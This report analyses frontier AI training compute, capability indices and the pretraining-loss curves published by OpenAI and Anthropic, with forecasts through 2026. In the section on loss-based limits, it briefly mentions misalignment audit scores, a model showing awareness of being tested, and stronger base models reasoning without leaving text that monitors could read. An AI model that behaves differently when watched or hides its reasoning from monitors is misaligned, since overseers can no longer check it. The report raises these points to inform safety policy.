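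This account is hard to distinguish from Epoch AI's, because both predict a pause followed by larger runs. They differ on whether OpenAI chose post-training because it was the better investment or fell back on it after pretraining went wrong. Both could be true, and a record of the runs OpenAI abandoned in 2024 and 2025 would help show how much each mattered. Neither account applies to xAI, which went ahead with Grok 3 and Grok 4 in the meantime.

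The lack of large clusters and the move to post-training are compatible explanations because they mostly apply to different years. In 2023 developers lacked the clusters to train a model like Grok 3, and reasoning methods were not yet diverting compute. By 2025 suitable clusters existed, but OpenAI still used a smaller run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. In both years developers also had reason to prefer models that were cheap to serve, but this was probably a secondary cause, since it limits a model's size more than its training compute.

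Hardware has since become less of a constraint, at least for the richest companies. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3x a year.

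*Slowdown After 2028* calculated that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would have enough chips in 2026 for a run of 4×10^27 FLOP. Astra used about a quarter of that. The site may not have been finished in time, but if it was, OpenAI again chose a smaller run than its hardware allowed.

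## What improved while the largest run did not grow

AI models became much more capable while the largest training run did not grow, but nearly all of the improvement came in the second half of that period. The best test scores barely moved for about a year after GPT-4 came out, then rose quickly from the spring of 2024, well before anyone released a model with clearly more training compute.

### Two measures of capability

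A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI works out how hard the benchmarks are relative to one another by looking at models that have taken several of them. A model earns a higher score by doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. Statistical models of this kind usually have the form

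expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's capability, b the benchmark's difficulty and a how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Fitting all the known scores at once lets analysts compare two models that never took the same test.

The ECI scale is arbitrary: Epoch AI sets it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so a ten-point gain is half the distance between those two models. A high score doesn't mean that a model can do a particular job. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the institute tried six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores of any model, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

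METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models carry out tasks on their own, uses a measure with a more concrete unit. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has each AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The value h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which its chance of success is 50%.

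A time horizon therefore describes how hard a task is for people, and AI models usually finish such tasks several times faster. The horizon is also an average over very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

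This measure is least reliable for long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those 31. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### Capability beside the record run

The table gives the highest known value of each measure at several dates. The time horizons come from METR's original set of tasks because it covers the most models.

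| Date | Record run (FLOP) | Best ECI score | Longest time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 2.5×10^24 | 118.6 (GPT-3.5) | 0.6 minutes (GPT-3.5) |
| March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 126.2 (GPT-4) | 5.4 minutes (GPT-4) |
| April 2024 | 5.0×10^25 | 127.6 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.6 minutes (a later GPT-4) |
| End of 2024 | 5.0×10^25 | 142.7 (o1) | 39 minutes (o1) |
| August 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 137 minutes (GPT-5) |
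| End of 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 289 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| June 2026 | 5.0×10^26 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | no reliable figure |
| November 2026 | about 9.5×10^26 | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | no reliable figure |

In the 13 months after GPT-4's release, the best ECI score rose by only 1.4 points. GPT-4's own score is uncertain by about five points either way, so the true gain could have been larger, but METR's revised figures show the same pause, with the original GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version at 3.6. The size of the largest training run was therefore a roughly accurate guide to progress that year.

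Over the next eight months the best score rose by 15 points, with no new record run. Almost 13 of those points came with o1-mini and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning models.

Grok 3 then raised the record for training compute sevenfold in February 2025, the biggest jump of the period, but its ECI score of 139.1 was below the 142.7 that o1 had reached two months earlier. The best ECI score had improved fastest while the compute record was unchanged.

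The fitted trend explains capability only a little better. Both kept rising while the largest run did not grow, but the trend rose at a roughly steady 5x a year, which can't explain why capability nearly paused for a year and then sped up.

### When progress sped up

To test whether the speed-up was real, Epoch AI fitted a line with one kink to the scores of the 17 models that set a new best ECI score between December 2021 and December 2025. The line fitted best with the kink at 8 April 2024. The best score grew by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

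The 90% interval for the size of the speed-up is wide, from 1.3x to 3.1x. The kinked line fit the data better than a straight one by 3.4 BIC points, less than the 5 to 10 that Lohn counts as strong evidence, and it fit better in about 80% of bootstrap samples. METR's time horizons showed a similar change, growing about 40% faster from October 2024.

METR's larger set of tasks makes the change in pace look bigger. On that set, time horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019 (3.6x a year), but every 131 days if the fit starts in 2023 (6.9x a year) and every 89 days if it starts in 2024 (17x a year). But part of the difference from METR's earlier results comes from the choice of tasks. On the original set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

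Epoch AI's interval for the date of the kink runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so the speed-up probably began before Grok 3. The interval also ends before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, which seems to count against reasoning models as the cause. But the early date is probably a result of fitting a line whose two halves have to meet. If scores really jumped in September, the line would have to start bending some months earlier to reach the new level.

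Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoided this problem by allowing jumps in the trend line. The study compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date, on four measures of capability. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier models only and checked how well it predicted results from the next six months. They then added one more data point and repeated the test.

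Progress sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index built from several mathematics benchmarks. The best forecasts came from separate trend lines for reasoning models and for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that they gain 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for other models. When the first reasoning model came out, their trend line was already about 5 points above the other.

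The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning programming problems called WeirdML, did not speed up, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not prepared models for such conditions. The WeirdML data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which may be too little to reveal a change.

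The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics tasks. Computers can check answers in those fields, so the fields suit reinforcement learning well, and AI companies have worked hard on them. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

DeepSeek's models offer a more direct test of the proposed cause. The company released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, less than a month later. By Epoch AI's estimates, R1 took only about 18% more total training compute, yet its ECI score was 6.6 points higher. The extra training clearly helped, but R1 also does much more computation while answering, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed. Epoch AI's own results have the same limitation, because reinforcement learning, long written-out reasoning and extra computation per answer all became common within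 a few months of each other.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If the requirement falls to a third each year, efficiency has grown 3x a year. Effective compute combines this with the compute a run actually uses:

effective compute = C × a^(t − t₀),

where C is training compute, a is the yearly gain in efficiency and t − t₀ is the number of years since a chosen reference date. Suppose a developer repeats a run of GPT-4's size two years later, after gains of 3x a year. Training compute is still 2.1×10^25 FLOP, but effective compute is 3 × 3 = 9 times higher, or 1.9×10^26. The new model should perform about as well as one trained on nine times the compute with the older methods.

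At the same rate, efficiency would have improved about sevenfold between GPT-4's release and the end of 2024. The compute used in the largest run grew by a factor of 2.4 over that period, so its effective compute would have grown about 17-fold, as much as actual compute grew from GPT-4 to Grok 3. On a logarithmic scale, better methods would account for about 70% of the growth in effective compute, compared with only about 40% when compute grows 4.5x a year.

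The figure of 3x a year comes from work on pretraining. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same few bodies of text. They started from the Chinchilla formula for loss and allowed each parameter and each token to become more useful at a constant yearly rate. The two gains combine as

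1 / T = 1 / T_N + 1 / T_D,

where T is the doubling time for effective compute, and T_N and T_D are the doubling times for the usefulness of parameters and data. If each doubled every 16 months, for example, effective compute would double every 8 months.

The researchers estimated that efficiency doubled every eight months over the whole period, which is 2.8x a year. The 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, or 1.8x to 5.3x a year, which over two years means a gain of between 3x and 28x. They also found that growth in compute had contributed more to better performance than growth in efficiency had.

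These results leave out post-training, which became much more important soon after the period they cover. In May 2025, Redwood Research guessed by eye that efficiency had been growing about 4.5x a year on the tasks people care about, even though the gain measured by pretraining loss might have fallen below 3x. It attributed most of the previous two years' progress to better algorithms rather than more training compute. This is consistent with the finding of Ho and colleagues, since it covers a different period and counts improvements that they excluded.

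Analysts find much higher rates when they measure how quickly later developers can match an existing model with less compute. Estimates of this catch-up rate for models released between 2023 and 2025 range from about 16x to 60x a year. DeepSeek-V2 illustrates the calculation. It came out 14 months after GPT-4 and scored within two ECI points of it with about a twentieth of the compute. If the two models are treated as equally capable, the compute needed to reach that level fell about 14x a year.

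Catch-up rates depend heavily on which model's score is the target. Llama 3.1 405B scored 129.0 in July 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B matched it two months later with a fifth of the compute. Meta had probably used more compute than it needed, since the gap would otherwise imply an improvement of roughly 20,000x a year. Grok 3 is an even clearer case, because DeepSeek-R1 had reached its score a month earlier with about a ninetieth of the compute.

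Even a fair catch-up rate should not be used to calculate effective compute at the frontier. Later developers can train on text written by a stronger model, and they know the goal is achievable. Newer models may also have been trained on material that resembles the benchmarks, or may use more computation to answer. These advantages help a small model imitate a large one but help much less in building a model better than any that exists. For the largest runs, a rate of roughly 3x to 5x a year is a more reasonable assumption.

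### Was GPT-4.5 a disappointment?

GPT-4.5 reversed the pattern of the flat stretch, because OpenAI used far more compute for a gain that many people found modest. By the estimates given earlier, it took 3 to 27 times as much compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days earlier, scored 141.8, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about half the lower compute figure for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matched GPT-4.5 within seven weeks.

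Redwood Research replied that the increase in effective compute may have been too small to look impressive. It added that OpenAI had probably not given the model much effective reinforcement learning, which is inconvenient at that size, so people were comparing it with models that had received this training.

The ECI supports both replies. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points above the original GPT-4 and about 2 points above the trend line for models without reasoning training. It falls short only when compared with reasoning models.

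Meta's Llama 3.1 models give a rough idea of how much a larger run should help when only its size changes. Meta trained three sizes on about the same amount of text, so their compute is roughly proportional to their number of parameters. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters added 10 points, and going from 70 billion to 405 billion added 3.5. The first step added about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the second added fewer than 5. At the second rate, 3 times the compute would add about 2 points, and 27 times would add between 6 and 7.

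GPT-4.5 also benefited from two more years of better methods. If these improved efficiency ninefold, its effective compute was 27 to 240 times GPT-4's, and it gained about 5 to 8 points per tenfold increase. That rate is at least as high as for the second Llama step. Three models from one company are weak evidence for a general rule, and the scores have wide margins of error, but these results don't suggest that larger runs had stopped producing better models.

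OpenAI never released a version of GPT-4.5 with reasoning training, probably because of the cost and time described in the previous section, so nobody outside the company knows how well one would have scored.

### Where compute predicts capability

Epoch AI's view that compute is the best available predictor of broad capability was easier to defend when its researchers first expressed it. In October 2024, a few weeks after the first reasoning models came out, Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla was interviewed on episode 37 of the podcast AXRP. He listed the growth of training compute first among the numbers worth memorising about AI and called it "one of the best predictors". In a later article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI said that more pretraining compute had once reliably meant a stronger model, but that this simple relationship had been breaking down.

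Over long periods, training compute still predicts capability well. Models trained with thousands of times more compute are better at almost everything, and no other measure covers as many models. But the long record also makes compute look like a better predictor than it is. Epoch AI notes that general capability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date, and the newest models tend to have the most compute. Compute would therefore correlate strongly with capability even if better methods had caused much of the improvement.

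Comparisons at a fixed level of compute show that methods mattered. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, plotted models' results on two benchmarks against their training compute. Accuracy rose with compute, but newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 beat older ones that had used the same amount. The plots left out o1 and many other leading models because nobody had a compute estimate for them, so they probably overstated how well compute predicts accuracy.

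A rule of thumb based on METR's data fails badly when training methods change. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a forum post, found that models trained with ten times the compute completed tasks five times as long, but warned that the data could not separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 6.6×10^25 FLOP to train, or 3 times as much as GPT-4. The rule would therefore predict that GPT-5 could complete tasks 2.2 times as long as GPT-4 could, but METR measured an increase to 25 times as long.

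Compute is also a poor guide to which company has the best model at a given time. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 by 3 ECI points in the summer of 2025, with about an eighth of the compute. That November the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored within a point of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of its compute.

Compute works best as a predictor when the models are about the same age, had similar training, and differ in compute by a factor of ten or more. The three Llama models meet these conditions. When the difference is only two or three times, or when one model is a reasoning model and the other is an older type, the training method can easily matter more.

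Training compute and scores rose together again in the autumn of 2026. GPT-6 Astra nearly doubled the compute record and scored 169 on the ECI, about 3 points above the trend for reasoning models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, about 6 points above the trend and close to the top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval. Anthropic has not disclosed Fable's training compute, so outsiders can't tell how much of its lead over Astra came from a larger run rather than better methods.

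## Pretraining loss as a more direct measure

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed from 2023 to the end of 2025, then fell steeply in 2026. The company published its figures on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic published its own twelve days later. Loss measures part of what a developer gets from the compute it puts into a training run, so the new figures offer a check on the compute record.

### What the number combines

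A model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token, and raising e to that power gives its perplexity. If OpenAI's chart uses natural logarithms averaged over tokens, as Raschka explains it, GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 gives a perplexity of 2.5, which is the uncertainty of a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Dividing the loss by the natural logarithm of 2 converts it to 1.3 bits per token, roughly the space a compression program built on the model would need for each token. Pachocki accordingly describes pretraining as training a compressor.

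In the Chinchilla formula, a larger training run lowers the loss by reducing the penalties for limited model size and limited data. Better data and methods have roughly the same effect. The loss reflects all of these changes at once, so an analyst doesn't have to estimate efficiency gains separately, as they would to calculate effective compute. For the same reason, an analyst can't tell from the loss alone how much of an improvement came from a larger run.

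The test text has to be new to the model, because a model can memorise text it has seen. OpenAI uses code from its own unpublished codebase. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on remarks by that model's developers, quotes them calling this code their best test of this kind, because they know it has not leaked into the training data.

Loss figures from different companies are not comparable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761, but this does not mean Claude is three times better at prediction. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own test data and units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Some text is easier to predict than other text, and units alone can make a large difference. If a token averages four characters, a loss of 0.8 per token equals 0.2 per character. Percentage changes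 in loss aren't comparable either, because each test has a different lowest possible loss.

### OpenAI's record since GPT-3.5

OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models, which are models before post-training. The table shows a selection, taken from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on both companies' data. The last column gives scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

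| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model | unreleased in November 2026 | 0.732 | |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the pretraining loss of released models by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, where the lines meet, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Steady growth in effective compute should make the loss fall more and more slowly as it nears its floor, so a speed-up of any size needs explaining.

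The figure of 7.1 for the speed-up is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, where the three researchers work, gives a range of about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. At least seven of the 13 models came out before 2026, so the steep segment is based on at most six.

The slow segment is also an average over very uneven progress. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, in about a year or less, but by only about 0.006 over the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1. The compute record was flat for nearly the same months. Ho and colleagues' estimate of efficiency gains implies that methods improved about sevenfold in that time, which should have lowered the loss noticeably if OpenAI had kept its models the same size. But OpenAI probably made GPT-4o much smaller than GPT-4, and may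 have used better methods to reach the same loss with a smaller model.

GPT-4.5 then lowered the best loss to 0.876. OpenAI's next models did not build on this, and o3 was back at 0.902 two months later. Mowshowitz observes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, and that pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3. The lowest loss to date therefore moves in steps, much like the size of the largest training run.

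There are some doubts about the measurements. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so they raise the loss per token. If the new tokens were 3% longer on average and OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal 0.878 in the old units, a gain nearly as large as GPT-4.5's. This could explain some of the flat period, but not the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

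Another objection is that newer models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a mixture of other material. The three sets of results correlated strongly, so the choice of code is less likely to explain OpenAI's curve, although OpenAI's models might behave differently.

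### A faster pace or a delayed one?

The fall in 2026 may mean that pretraining research sped up. The LessWrong user gw suggests instead that OpenAI's delayed scaling and two years of accumulated improvements arrived together, starting with Spud, the base model for GPT-5.5. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation unless there is a better one.

The dates fit this account fairly well. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, two months after METR's breakpoint. gw allows five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, while outside estimates for a very large run are usually three to four months. OpenAI therefore had time for a larger run, or for a few overlapping ones. The compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra is well above any for GPT-4.5, which also suggests a large increase in scale.

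But Spud accounts for little of the fall. GPT-5.5's loss was about the same as GPT-4.5's, so Spud returned OpenAI to a level it had first reached 14 months earlier. The improvement began with GPT-5.3, before OpenAI released Spud, and most of it came in the seven months after Spud. gw's explanation therefore depends mostly on the larger runs that followed Spud.

A rough calculation can test whether stored-up progress would be enough. GPT-4 used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.5. With the exponent of 0.120 from OpenAI's GPT-4 experiments, that increase should have removed 22% of the loss above the floor. The loss fell by 0.08, so GPT-3.5's loss would have been about 0.36 above the floor, which puts the floor at about 0.63. If better methods also helped GPT-4, the floor would be higher, though probably not above 0.68, because OpenAI discusses reaching that level.

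The next table shows the effective compute, relative to GPT-4, that each model's loss implies with these two floors. The last column combines the estimates of actual compute with efficiency gains of 3x a year, assuming that GPT-6.2 Astra used about as much compute as GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Effective compute implied by loss | Effective compute expected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 3 to 4 times GPT-4's | 27 to 240 times |
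| GPT-6.2 Astra | 540 to 6,000 times | about 2,500 times |
| Internal model | 4,300 to 240,000 times | unknown |

By pretraining loss, GPT-4.5 is far behind where steady progress would have put it, a worse result than its ECI score suggested. GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly where steady progress since GPT-4 would have led, so its low loss could reflect catching up after a delay. For the internal model, a run about twice as large as Astra's would explain the low end of its range, but only much faster research would explain the high end.

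These results are very sensitive to where the floor is, and the exponent comes from models several years older than Astra. They still show that a sevenfold change in slope can occur without a change in the long-run rate of progress. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of 0.041 a year, nearly twice METR's slow rate and about a quarter of its fast one.

The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and predicted further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would get from the internal model's 0.732 to that range in two and a half to four months at METR's fast rate, or in about 17 to 28 months at the slow rate. It is also unclear what a model in that range could do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer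 Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### Anthropic's curve

If better tools or methods had sped up pretraining across the industry, Anthropic's loss should also have fallen faster in 2026. The losses and scores below come from 机器之心. Its article dates Fable 5.2 to September 2026, but the table uses 9 November, the date of Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

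| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
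| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year. Over the seven months from Mythos Preview to the November release of Fable 5.2, it fell by 0.013, which is almost the same rate, 0.022 a year. If the second period ends with the internal model instead, the rate is about twice as high, 0.043 a year. But Anthropic must have had unreleased models in earlier years too, so including one only at the end makes recent progress look faster than it was.

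According to Techkoll, METR concludes that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests that part of the contrast may come from the years before, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. This supports the idea that something specific to OpenAI caused much of the break in its trend, but only weakly, because the two series use different data and METR warns against comparing them directly.

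The loss of Anthropic's models was uneven too. Three successive Sonnet models, released over eight months, all had a loss of about 0.279. A developer can build several products from similar base models, or choose a base that is cheap to run. The loss of its released models can therefore stay level while its research advances.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. The three Sonnet models had equal losses, yet their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, which hardly changes the loss. Writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't lower the loss either.

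Ivanov tried to measure how much of models' progress does not show up in their pretraining loss. Ivanov used 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicted each model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so 52% of that pace would remain if loss stopped falling. The interval for this share is wide, from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

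OpenAI's models show the same separation between capability and pretraining loss over time. In the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, the score on Anthropic's index rose at 24 points a year while the loss barely changed. Over the next 19 months, to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose more slowly, at 17 points a year, even though the loss fell by 0.141.

In a research note of 5 December 2026, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested why neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index bent when OpenAI's loss did. According to Techkoll, they think models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use a series of output tokens. Both indices let a model write as much as is useful, so better use of those tokens could raise scores while the loss stays level. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from better use of tokens until 2025 and more from better prediction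 in 2026, its overall progress could look steady throughout.

That explanation is consistent with GPT-4o and o3, but METR presents it only as a possibility, in a format that gets less review than its reports. A stronger test would measure, separately from loss, how much each model gains from extra tokens. Without such a measurement, the second factor could be a label for whatever the loss doesn't explain.

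The dates of the capability speed-ups also differ by company. LessWrong user nostalgebraist finds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same single boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times. If so, OpenAI's capability break came well over a year before its loss break and had a different cause.

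### Loss as a basis for limits

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures partly to propose that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Benchmark scores approach their maximum as models improve, but loss does not saturate in the same way, and developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning.

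Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. A limit set between GPT-4.5's loss and o3's would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index.

Developers could also make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. 机器之心 lists some of Kaplan's examples, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding other training goals, or testing on text in an unfamiliar format. The finished product might be just as good, and customers don't pay for low loss. But a developer who wanted to lower a model's score on a broad capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor might catch the lie.

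Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with more intense reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits of its latest models, those with stronger pretraining had lower (better) misalignment scores: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. Stronger base models carry a risk too, because they can do more reasoning without writing it down where monitors could read it. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track capability after training as well.

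### Where loss and compute disagree

In Anthropic's release, co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. 机器之心 reports this alongside Kaplan's view that total training compute now reflects capability much less well than loss does. McCandlish said "most", so a larger run is possible, but his statement makes the guess of about 10^27 FLOP for Claude Mythos harder to believe. If Fable 5.2 is among the models below 10^26, it outscored GPT-6 Astra on the ECI with at most about a tenth of the compute.

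Unlike a list of training runs, loss can reveal this kind of efficiency. It can also show whether a large run worked. Estimates of GPT-4.5's compute span a factor of nine and don't measure how well OpenAI used the hardware. The model's loss shows a gain over GPT-4 but suggests that the gain was smaller than the investment should have produced.

Neither training compute nor pretraining loss would have ranked OpenAI's models of early 2025 correctly by capability. GPT-4.5 probably had more training compute than o3 and certainly had a lower loss, yet o3 was the stronger model. Loss figures cover only two developers and begin with GPT-3.5, so compute is still the only one of the two measures that works for comparing companies or for models from before 2022.

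## Using the two measures without misreading them

Most mistakes with training compute come from using the largest run to judge how fast compute is growing, or using the trend line to predict a particular model's compute. The mistakes get larger when people use these numbers in forecasts and laws. Defensible choices of growth rate and starting model produce compute forecasts for the end of 2030 that differ by a factor of more than 200.

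### Misreading the record run

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 13 months after GPT-5 and used about 14 times as much compute to train it, so the lack of much larger OpenAI models in 2025 was not the end of scaling. It was easy to read that way at the time. Transformer reported that GPT-4.5's poor reception reinforced doubts about scaling within AI companies, and Josh You of Epoch AI thought OpenAI itself considered the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. GPT-5 then broke the pattern of ever larger GPT models.

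The error was to treat one company's choice as a limit on what larger runs could do. The record stays level in both cases, so we can't use it to tell a choice from a limit. Construction is a better clue, because developers have less reason to build larger clusters if they have given up on larger runs. Epoch AI tracks the largest single data center, which had the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 that June. This evidence is imperfect, since companies also need chips to serve users, but it correctly suggested that developers had not given up on larger runs.

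The opposite error is to treat a single jump as the new growth rate. Training compute grew about 12x a year from GPT-5 to Astra, but only because GPT-5 was an unusually small run for its date.

A longer series can mislead in the same way. Parekh notes that OpenAI used fifty million times as much compute for Astra as for GPT-1 eight years earlier, which is about 9x a year. Bhatia's figures for the models in between show that most of this growth came early. GPT-2 alone took 300 times as much compute as GPT-1. Compute grew about 19x a year from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and about 3x a year from GPT-4 to Astra. GPT-1 had used roughly a ten-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's compute, so for the first few years OpenAI was catching up with the record, which it can't do again.

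### Misreading the trend line

A trend of 5x a year does not mean that each year brings a model five times larger than the last. The table shows the record among released models at the end of each year.

| Year | Record run (FLOP) | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.5×10^24 | |
| 2023 | 5.0×10^25 | 20x |
| 2024 | 5.0×10^25 | none |
| 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | 10x |
| 2026, to 5 December | about 9.5×10^26 | 1.9x |

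Growth averaged 4.4x a year, but no single year's growth was close to that. The average is also slightly high because the period starts just before GPT-4's release. Because growth was so uneven, Rahman and colleagues' forecast of a 10^26 FLOP run in 2024 missed by seven weeks, even though its growth rate was about right.

Because the record for the largest training run makes large jumps only every two years or so, a forecast of its size in a particular month can be wrong by a factor of about 20 even when the growth rate is correct. It is safer to forecast when the record will pass a given level, and to allow a year or so either way.

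With the exponent of 0.120 from OpenAI's GPT-4 experiments, five times the compute removes about 18% of the loss above the floor. A common mistake is to assume that it makes a model five times as capable. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, "five times as capable" has no meaning because the zero point is arbitrary.

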